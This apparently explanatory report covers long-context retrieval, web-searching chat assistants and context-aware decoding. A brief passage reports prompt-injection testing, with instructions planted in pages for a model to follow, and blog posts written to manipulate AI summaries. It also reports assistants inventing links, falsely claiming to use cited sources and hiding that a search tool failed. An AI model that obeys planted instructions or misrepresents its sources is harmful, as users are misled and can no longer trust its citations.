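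The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more readily. GPT-5.4's five-point loss on the JAMA cases suggests that weak passages still cause errors in stronger models, although those cases were multiple-choice questions and did not measure abstention. A sufficiency check would also miss overruled opinions, which are one of the main problems in law. An overruled opinion can answer a question completely and therefore count as sufficient context, so a legal research tool would still need another way to check whether the opinion is good law.

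## Long prompts and how accuracy falls as they grow

A retrieval system can only give the model what its search finds, and the searches in law and medicine often missed what was needed. If the collection is small enough, an operator can skip the search and put every document in the prompt, which then includes every relevant passage in the collection. But the model has to find the relevant lines itself, and the operator pays for it to process all of the text.

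Long prompts are a fairly new option. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes one of the people behind Google's research tool NotebookLM, who could fit about 1,500 words in the context window in 2022 and up to 1.5 million in late 2024. By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sold models with windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words.

### Lost in the middle

Early models with long context windows often overlooked information in their prompts. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used evidence less well when it was near the middle of a long prompt than at the beginning or end. The effect became known by the title of their paper, *Lost in the Middle*.

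Anthropic had a similar problem that year with Claude 2.1, which could take up to 200,000 tokens. The model scored 27% on the company's own test, which asked about a single sentence deep inside a long text. According to Willison, the score rose to 98% when Anthropic made the answer begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The model could evidently retrieve the sentence, but often didn't do so without that opening.

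Results like these encouraged developers to treat errors on long prompts as failures to find the evidence. The usual test was "needle in a haystack", in which the model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Models soon got nearly perfect scores, so the problem seemed solved.

### Separating finding from using

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models that can find the evidence in a long prompt use it as well as they would in a short one. They split each short problem into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, where models find text most easily, and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between.

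In one of the four tasks, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other three tasks came from standard benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programs (HumanEval). In a separate run, the team asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. The team used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives percentages, first for the original short problem and then with 30,000 added tokens.

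| Model and task | Solved | Copied exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, sum of variables | 96.0 → 11.0 | 100.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8 → 75.5 | 99.1 → 89.0 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2 → 39.0 | 97.0 → 97.0 |
| Llama, programs | 57.3 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 89.2 |
| Mistral, sum of variables | 68.0 → 2.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6 → 36.4 | 95.3 → 84.6 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1 → 33.8 | 97.4 → 68.5 |
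| Mistral, programs | 34.8 → 0.0 | 81.5 → 91.0 |

The clearest case is Llama on the exam questions. It copied the problems as reliably as before, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points to 39%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Most of that drop had already happened at 7,500 tokens, although Llama's developer, Meta, says it can take 128,000. Mistral's window is only 32,000 tokens, so its results at 30,000 come from near its limit.

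The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title is a little too strong. Llama and Mistral copied the evidence when prompted to, but the team did not ask them to copy it before solving the problem. A model may be able to reproduce a passage and still not use it when it answers directly, as the old result for Claude 2.1 suggests. The copying test does show that the text was still readable to the model.

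### Removing the distraction

The essays might have done the damage by distracting the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, which carry almost no information. They also tried putting the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence stood right next to the question. Finally they masked the filler, which means that they blocked the model from attending to it at all. The model then worked from exactly the same text as in the short version, except that the evidence and the question were numbered as if they stood 30,000 tokens apart. These are Llama's losses in percentage points at that length:

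| Filler | Variables | Mathematics | Exam questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked filler between them | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Distraction accounts for part of the loss, since essays usually did more harm than spaces, but no single cause explains the rest. Distance can't explain the loss when the spaces came first, because the evidence was then as close to the question as in the short prompt. When the filler was masked, the model had nothing irrelevant to attend to, which leaves only distance. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier work that attributes the problem to training, in which models seem to get too little practice with some positions. That explanation fits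 the masked condition best, although masking also produces an input unlike any the model saw in training. The team ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points between conditions mean little.

In one of the paper's examples of such a failure, the prompt stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a request for x3. The model wrote that x2 is 100, but three lines later it wrote that it couldn't work out x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. The answer contains no invented facts, so it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, but it shows that a longer prompt can also lead a model to report information as missing just after writing it down.

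### Larger models and the remedy

The team also tested three larger commercial models of the time, using spaces as filler. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on the variables, and it fell by at most 3.1 points on the exam questions and programs and at most 8.5 on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics at 30,000 tokens, and its largest loss was 11 points on programs at 7,500. The figures for Claude are hard to trust. They are identical for two unrelated tasks, which suggests a copying mistake. Its reported accuracy on the exam questions also fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below what guessing would achieve, so many of the answers were probably refusals or in the wrong format.

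So the large losses were mostly in small models. Du and colleagues ran the copying test only on the small models because the commercial ones sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini therefore show that accuracy often drops with length, but not that the models had found the evidence.

Their remedy is to give the model the full prompt and have it copy out the relevant parts, then start a fresh prompt with only those parts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points with no filler, so some of the gain probably comes from restating the problem rather than from shortening the prompt.

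GPT-4o gained less because its accuracy had fallen less without the remedy. On a set of questions that require searching through many documents, its accuracy fell from 71.2% at 4,000 tokens to 63.2% at 128,000 without the remedy, and from 73.2% to 65.4% with it. The largest gain at any length was four points. The method also depends on accurate copying, and the small models did worse with it on these questions because they picked out the wrong text in the first step. In effect, the model does its own retrieval and can miss something just as a separate retrieval system can, and the operator still pays for it to read the full prompt once.

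### Chroma's test of 18 models

A few months earlier, Hong, Troynikov and Huber had tested 18 models in *Context Rot*, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers worked at Chroma, which sells a retrieval database and so benefits if long prompts work badly. However, they published their code, and their main finding, that accuracy fell as the prompt grew even though the task stayed the same, agrees with that of Du and colleagues.

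Much of their work used harder versions of the needle test. Accuracy fell faster as prompts grew when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. A single near miss in the text also lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further, with a larger effect in longer prompts. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", the right answer was to write every week, and one near miss gave a college professor's advice to write every day. The hidden sentence's position made no notable difference, so the lost-in-the-middle effect no longer appeared, at least on this task.

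Near misses matter for factual work because a full set of guidelines or case law contains many of them. Retrieval doesn't necessarily help, since a similarity search tends to select them too. The models also failed in different ways. Claude models gave the fewest false answers and often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models gave the most false answers, usually stated confidently.

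Another experiment, closer to ordinary use, tested models on 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting models reason first narrowed the gap but did not close it. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

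Chroma's experiment shows that 300 well-chosen tokens work better than 113,000, which seems to support retrieval strongly. But the short prompts came from people who had marked the relevant parts in advance, and no real search works that well, as the medical study by Kim and colleagues showed. The experiment doesn't show whether text chosen by an ordinary search engine would also work better than the full 113,000 tokens.

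### Newer scores on recall tests

Recall from long prompts has improved a great deal since then. In one common test, MRCR, the model is given a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, and it must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores for the version with eight such requests. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, against 91.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 512,000 and one million tokens, it scored 96.3%, against 73.8%. The announcement gives no scores for Claude or Gemini on this test.

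Anthropic's models have improved as well. On the same family of tests at a million tokens, the news site Aigazine reports 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, against about 18.5% for an earlier Claude. More recent models have been tested on GraphWalks, which fills the prompt with a network of linked nodes through which the model must trace connections. Agentpedia, a site for developers, quotes scores from Anthropic's documentation of June 2026. On the task of exploring outward from a starting node, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the simpler task of finding which nodes link to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. The benchmark table on the product page for the current Claude Fable 5.2 has no test of this kind.

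A score of 100% on MRCR is consistent with Du and colleagues' findings, because MRCR measures something close to their copying test. Llama could also copy the exam questions perfectly while getting many more of them wrong. GraphWalks requires the model to use what it finds, but its network grows with the prompt, as Hong and colleagues point out, so the task gets harder as well as longer. Either the added length or the added difficulty may explain Mythos 5's 12-point decline.

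Both tests ask about things that are in the text, but users often need to know what is missing, such as whether a contract lacks a termination clause. AbsenceBench, a 2025 test, gave models a document and a copy with some parts removed, and asked what had been removed. In Willison's summary, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on average but only 30.9% when the documents were changes to program code. The AbsenceBench paper suggests that models have trouble with this task because a gap contains no words for them to attend to. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

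A current frontier model probably wouldn't lose 24 points from 30,000 tokens of filler, given that GPT-4o lost so little. But people still use small models where data must stay on site. Llama-3.1-8B, which lost the 24 points, is also the small model that Kim and colleagues tested on hospital records. A short prompt is still the safer choice with such a model.

### What a long prompt costs

In a standard language model, each token attends to itself and every token before it, so a prompt of n tokens requires n(n+1)/2 comparisons at each layer. This number grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A 2,000-token prompt needs about two million comparisons, while a 100,000-token prompt, which is 50 times as long, needs about five billion, or 2,500 times as many. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length.

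Providers charge by the token, sometimes with a surcharge for very long prompts. The larger problem for the user is that a model keeps nothing from one question to the next, so the whole document collection has to be sent again each time. Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the KV cache for the documents and loads it for the next question instead of computing it again. This only works if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, so the documents have to come first and the question last. If someone edits a document, the provider must recompute everything from the edit onward.

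Take a collection of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for text read from the cache. Without caching, the model reads 100 million tokens of documents:

1,000 × 0.1 million × $8 per million = $800

With caching, the first question costs more because Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes. If this rate applies to Fable 5.2, storing the collection costs $1. The other 999 questions cost two cents each, for a total of about $21.

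The same calculation works for the other leading companies. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists prices of $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $10 for storing it. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists an input price of $3, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists a cached price of $0.15. The last column below shows the cost of sending only 2,000 tokens of retrieved passages with each question, as in the hospital example, excluding the cost of the search.

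| Model | Whole collection, no cache | Whole collection, cached | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $800 | $21 | $16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $800 | $41 | $16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $300 | $15 | $6 |

The Gemini figure excludes cache storage, which Google charged for by the hour when it introduced caching in 2024. Including 100-token questions and 200-token answers would add $8.80 to each Claude and GPT figure and $3.30 to the Gemini figure. Reasoning could add much more, because providers bill it as output. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per question, Fable 5.2 would cost another $80, several times the price of the cached documents.

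At this size, caching removes most of the price advantage of retrieval if the questions come in quick succession. If the five-minute cache always expires before the next question, the operator pays the storage price every time, and the total rises to $1,000, more than without caching. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache at twice the input price. Suppose staff ask 20 questions within an hour each day for 50 days. The operator then stores the collection 50 times at $1.60 and reads it 950 times at two cents, for a total of $99.

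Retrieval is cheaper again for larger collections, because the search can return 2,000 tokens however many documents it covers. Those tokens cost 1.6 cents per question with either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A cached collection of 500,000 tokens costs 10 cents per question with Fable 5.2. It costs 40 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

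## Chat assistants that search the web

The web is far too large for any context window, and nobody vets it, whereas the legal and medical tools searched documents that a publisher or journal had selected. ChatGPT or Gemini may find a court ruling, an advertisement or a joke, and each enters the prompt as text in the same way. This is still explicit injection, but the model now decides whether to search, what to search for and when it has read enough, which an operator decided in the hospital example.

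### The search loop

One test question in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) asks for the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave the drug with database number DB11978 orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases. The model first has to determine whether it can answer without searching. If it searches, it writes a query in a fixed format, and the surrounding program recognizes the format and passes the query to a search engine. The program adds the results to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A search for the number should give the drug's name, and a second search for the name may find the agency's decision. The model then answers "October" and links to the page. In this test, models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question.

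An assistant may fail to search when it should, because nothing in a model's weights marks a fact as out of date. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, reports that in late May 2025, three weeks after the election of Leo XIV, broadcasters asked assistants who the Pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died in April. Gemini gave no link, so it probably answered from memory. Copilot linked to the Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death right after calling him the current pope. Copilot stated the outdated fact despite having the new one available, which is the kind of knowledge conflict that context-aware decoding is meant to resolve.

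A confident model may also reject the premise of a question. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it called this a misconception, suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion, and cited no sources. When a Dutch broadcaster asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini answered correctly but said that such a widely known fact didn't need a link to a recent news story. It could have given the same reason for its answer about the Pope, which was not correct.

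A model that does search can still choose a bad page or misread a good one. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", although the White House page it cited describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that, on fast-moving stories, assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. When broadcasters tested the assistants in several languages, all four struggled with the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

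When a search fails, the model needs to tell the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### The same model with and without search

The best way to measure what search contributes is to ask one model the same questions with the tool on and off. Such comparisons are scarce for current models. In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, but it does not separate answers that used search from answers that didn't. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes results on closed-book questions, which a model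 must answer from memory. Right and wrong answers both became more common, as with Fable 5.1.

Cheng and colleagues report two older comparisons of scores with and without search. On an early set of questions that take two steps to answer, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. For their own test, the team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so that model's score without search on the remaining 1,884 questions is zero by design. With search, it answered 60% correctly, declined to answer 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong.

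The second gain is much larger partly because the team kept only questions on which search could help but not hurt. Some of that gain may also come from retrying, since a model that misses a question once may get it right on another try without search. The eight-point gain has neither problem, but it comes from models that were probably worse at searching than current ones.

Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. The startup Oumi tested them for the New York Times on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. According to Particle News' *Study says Google's AI Overviews miss about 1 in 10 answers*, the summaries were wrong 9% of the time with Gemini 3, while Gemini 3 on its own was wrong 28% of the time in an internal Google test. The difference would imply a large benefit from search, but the figures come from separate tests, and Google disputes Oumi's method.

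Models that can all search the web still differ widely in how often they make false claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers real ChatGPT conversations and models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 with reasoning made at least one major false claim in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22.0% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. "Browsing enabled" means only that a model could search, so some of the difference may come from how often each one searched.

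### FACTS: memory, search and a given document

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the FACTS Benchmark Suite in December with Kaggle, the data science platform that runs the tests. One part consists of 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. In the search part, every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so that differences in scores come from the models. The grounding part tests whether a long answer relies only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. A fourth part, on images, is less relevant here.

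The percentages in the table are from December 2025. "Wrong" is the share of answers that were neither correct nor abstentions. For memory, it includes a few answers that the grader could not settle.

| Model | Memory, right | Memory, wrong | Search, right | Search, wrong | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 74.2 |
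| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 18.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 58.3 |

The memory and search questions are different, so the difference between their columns does not measure the effect of search. But the models perform much more similarly when they can search. From memory, GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined 67.6%. With search, it answered 67.9% correctly and made fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because it still declined more often. A small model that searches and sometimes declines to answer may therefore be a reasonable choice where false answers do more harm than missing ones.

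Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering with search but five points lower at keeping to a supplied document. Finding a right answer and staying faithful to a text seem to be fairly separate skills.

These are Google's tests, and Gemini models graded the memory and search answers, which could favor Google's models. But the search part put Google's models at a disadvantage, because the team removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer unaided and some that Gemini could answer with search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these scores appeared.

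### News questions in 14 languages

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem, minor or significant, in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

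| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for many of the problems. Excluding Gemini, about 34% of the answers had a significant problem and about 18% had a sourcing problem. The four assistants had accuracy problems at similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

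The test's wording may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and Gemini often only claimed to comply. In 54% of its answers, it made a false or uncheckable claim about its sources, such as "according to CBC News" above five links, none of them to CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. Few ordinary users phrase questions that way, but 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which is a problem for any user. The BBC's Gemini answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which later had the second-highest grounding score of the 15 models in FACTS. The model could evidently follow a document, so the trouble was probably in how it searched and credited its sources.

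The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Their findings on quotations are the easiest to verify. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in them. In one, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, even though the first test had used paid versions of three of the assistants. Assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% in the full study (17 of 3,113) compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. The EBU cites a similar trend from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% to zero in the year to August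 2025, as they adopted web search. This fits Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstain less when they have related text, whether or not it contains the answer.

In October 2025, the EBU (2025) wrote that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the old figures the following July, so new results had probably not been published by then. A smaller check by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) suggests that the problem persists. In August 2026, several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them. In the later cases, a correction was online, but the models either did not find it or did not use it.

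### How a citation can fail to support a claim

A link suggests that the claim came from the linked page, but this isn't guaranteed. The model can state a fact from memory and then cite the page that best matches the topic, or combine figures from two pages and cite only one. A model that writes out web addresses itself can also invent them, because addresses follow patterns, as prose does.

The broadcasters found that ChatGPT answered a question about China's exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. Three of the assistants gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to pages that did not exist. Some invented links pointed to broadcasters' own sites, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the "Gulf of America" but used only three. The unused pages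 included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Yle called such links "ceremonial citations".

Perplexity also treated the lack of a report as evidence that an event had not happened. It found nothing on the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not made one. Checking the link would not have exposed this error, since the site contained no such report.

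For AI Overviews, Oumi measured how often the links support the answer. Its program saved each summary, collected the text of the cited pages and had GPT-5 judge whether the answer was correct. Oumi's own model then judged whether the pages supported each sentence. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Over the same period, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported:

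Gemini 2: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

Gemini 3: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

The standard is strict, because a summary can fail on a minor detail, and the judging model makes mistakes, but the decline is still large. One possible reason is that a model with better recall relies less on the pages it retrieves. The FACTS scores fit this explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro answered better from memory than its predecessor but was worse at keeping to a document. Users then get more correct answers, but it is harder for them to tell which ones are correct.

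A citation can also mislead even when it supports the claim. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that presents itself as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it benefits from such findings. A check like Oumi's would miss this problem because it tests only whether a page contains the claim, not who published it.

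### Pages written to mislead

Anyone can publish false text on the web in the hope that a model will repeat it. Very little text may be enough. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that self-published blog posts can manipulate AI Overviews and mentions a BBC podcast host who did so, but this anecdote doesn't establish how often such attempts succeed or how little text they need. Results on organized propaganda are more encouraging. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a related danger, instructions planted in a page or file for the model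 to follow. On 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that ignores planted instructions can still repeat a planted falsehood, which looks like any other statement on a page.

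## Context-aware decoding: changing how the next word is chosen

A model may state a fact from its training even when its search has found a newer one, as Copilot's answer about the Pope showed. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. They gave it a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. It answered "Two", which was true before the 2022 tournament.

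Better search can't fix such a knowledge conflict, because the right passage is already in the prompt. Shi and colleagues instead changed how the model chooses the next token. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), needs no training and leaves the prompt as it is.

### How the calculation works

For each token, a program runs the model twice, once on the passage and the question and once on the question alone. The second run shows what the model would answer from memory. The program then computes a new score for every token in the vocabulary:

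new score = (1 + a) × score with the passage − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the one in the passage and the one the model learned in training.

| | Score of passage's answer | Score of remembered answer | Probability of passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0 | 3.0 | 5% |
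| With the passage | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| CAD, a = 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 68% |

The passage raised the score of its answer by 2 and lowered the score of the remembered answer by 0.5. CAD adds another half of each change, which puts the passage's answer ahead. At a = 1, it adds the full change again, and the passage's answer reaches a probability of 88%.

The formula does not account for whether the passage is true. If the passage is an outdated guideline or a planted falsehood, and the model had learned the right answer, the same arithmetic lowers the probability of that answer from 62% to 32%.

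CAD can produce a wrong answer even when the passage is right. If the correct answer already scores highly without the passage, the passage can't raise that score much, but it may greatly raise the scores of other words it contains. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. The question was who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage contained the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". With ordinary decoding the model correctly answered Rashida Jones, but with CAD it answered Zooey Rice.

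Suppose, for example, that Jones scores 5 without the passage and 5.5 with it, while Rice scores 0 without it and 4 with it. Ordinary decoding gives Jones a probability of 82%. At a = 0.5, the new scores are 5.75 for Jones and 6 for Rice, so Jones's probability falls to 44%.

### Gains under conflict, losses without it

Most studies of these methods use a test called NQ-Swap. It pairs real search questions with Wikipedia passages that answer them, then replaces the answer in each passage with another name of the same type. A model scores a point only if it gives the substituted name. The test imitates a passage that is newer than the model's training data, but the answers it counts as correct are false. A high score therefore shows that a model follows its passage, not that it makes fewer factual errors.

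Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for questions with conflicts. With CAD, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original passages. For summaries of news articles, they used a = 0.5, and an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. FLAN-T5, a Google model whose training had included the original questions, was the exception. Its larger version gained four points on NQ-Swap but lost three on the original passages.

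On newer models, the losses are much larger. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 70B on NQ-Swap and on five ordinary datasets, including TriviaQA. Most of the five supply a passage or table that contains the answer. The results table also includes the paper's own method, AdaCAD, and a later one, CoCoA, which Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025) tested on the same data in *CoCoA*. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

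| Decoding | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | Average of five ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| CAD, a = 1 | 81.3 | 54.6 | 50.7 |
| AdaCAD | 70.1 | 88.8 | 68.4 |
| CoCoA | 88.3 | 93.0 | 75.8 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) gained 26 points where the passage contradicted the model but lost 36 on TriviaQA. To confirm that the loss came from passages that agreed with the model, Wang and colleagues wrote Llama 3 70B's own answers into the passages for 500 questions. CAD lowered accuracy on these questions from 88.2% to 64.0%. It also reordered the 20 most likely tokens about as much as it did on NQ-Swap, even though these passages didn't conflict with the model.

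Lowering the strength, a, reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. When the team chose a separate value of a for each dataset, the smaller Llama 3 8B got 79.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 40.2% at a = 1 and 85.7% with ordinary decoding. An operator also can't know in advance which questions will involve a conflict.

### Adaptive strength

For every token, AdaCAD sets a to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the passage. This measure is related to KL divergence and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. In the two worked examples, a is 0.13 and 0.08. With these values, Rashida Jones keeps a probability of 77%, but the passage's answer in the first example rises only from 38% to 46%, so the remembered answer is still more likely.

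AdaCAD barely lowered scores on the ordinary datasets, but it gained only 14 points on NQ-Swap, a little over half of CAD's gain. Its average on the ordinary datasets was no better than ordinary decoding's, so its overall advantage came entirely from the altered passages.

CoCoA's scores are the best in the table, but they are hard to reconcile with its published formula. The formula takes a weighted average of the model's log-probabilities with and without the passage, with weights between 0 and 1. In the first worked example, the remembered answer leads by 3 without the passage and by 0.5 with it, so it leads in any such average. The formula can make a model rely more on memory than ordinary decoding does, but it can't put the passage's answer ahead in a case like this. Yet accuracy on NQ-Swap rose by 33 points. The team's code may differ from the formula, and an independent group would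 need to repeat the test before anyone relied on these scores.

### A control that works in both directions

Since neither the passage nor the memory is always right, an operator may want to choose which one the model favors. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, built a method for this called CK-PLUG. It first looks for signs of conflict. If the passage makes the model less certain about the next token, as measured by entropy, CK-PLUG adjusts the scores, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The adjusted score is

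α × log P(without) + (1 − α) × log [P(with) / P(without)]

where P(with) and P(without) are the token's probabilities with and without the passage. At α = 1 only memory counts, and at α = 0 only the change that the passage caused. In the first worked example, the passage's answer would get 5% at one end and 92% at the other.

On questions with altered passages, Llama 3 8B normally gave the passage's answer in 43.9% of cases and the remembered answer in 34.1%. These figures changed to 63.5% and 7.3% at α = 0, and to 22.5% and 57.6% at α = 1. The control clearly works, but the passages in this test were false, and the setting that made the model follow them most often also suppressed most of its remembered answers.

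Bi and colleagues also offer an automatic mode, which sets α by comparing the model's confidence with and without the passage. They report gains on six kinds of retrieval task. However, confidence is an imperfect guide because a model can be highly confident in an outdated fact.

### Passages that are irrelevant or disagree

The tests so far mostly supplied a passage that contained an answer. In practice, a search often returns irrelevant text, as the legal and medical studies showed, and CAD then amplifies whatever that text suggests. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions about photographs. A contrast of fixed strength, using only the top search result, beat most other methods when the search was good but got much worse as search quality fell. The paper's method runs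 the model separately on each retrieved text and weights the scores by search rank. The lowest-ranked texts get a negative weight, so the answers they favor score lower. This method did best at every level of search quality tested, but it depends on the search engine to rank the texts well.

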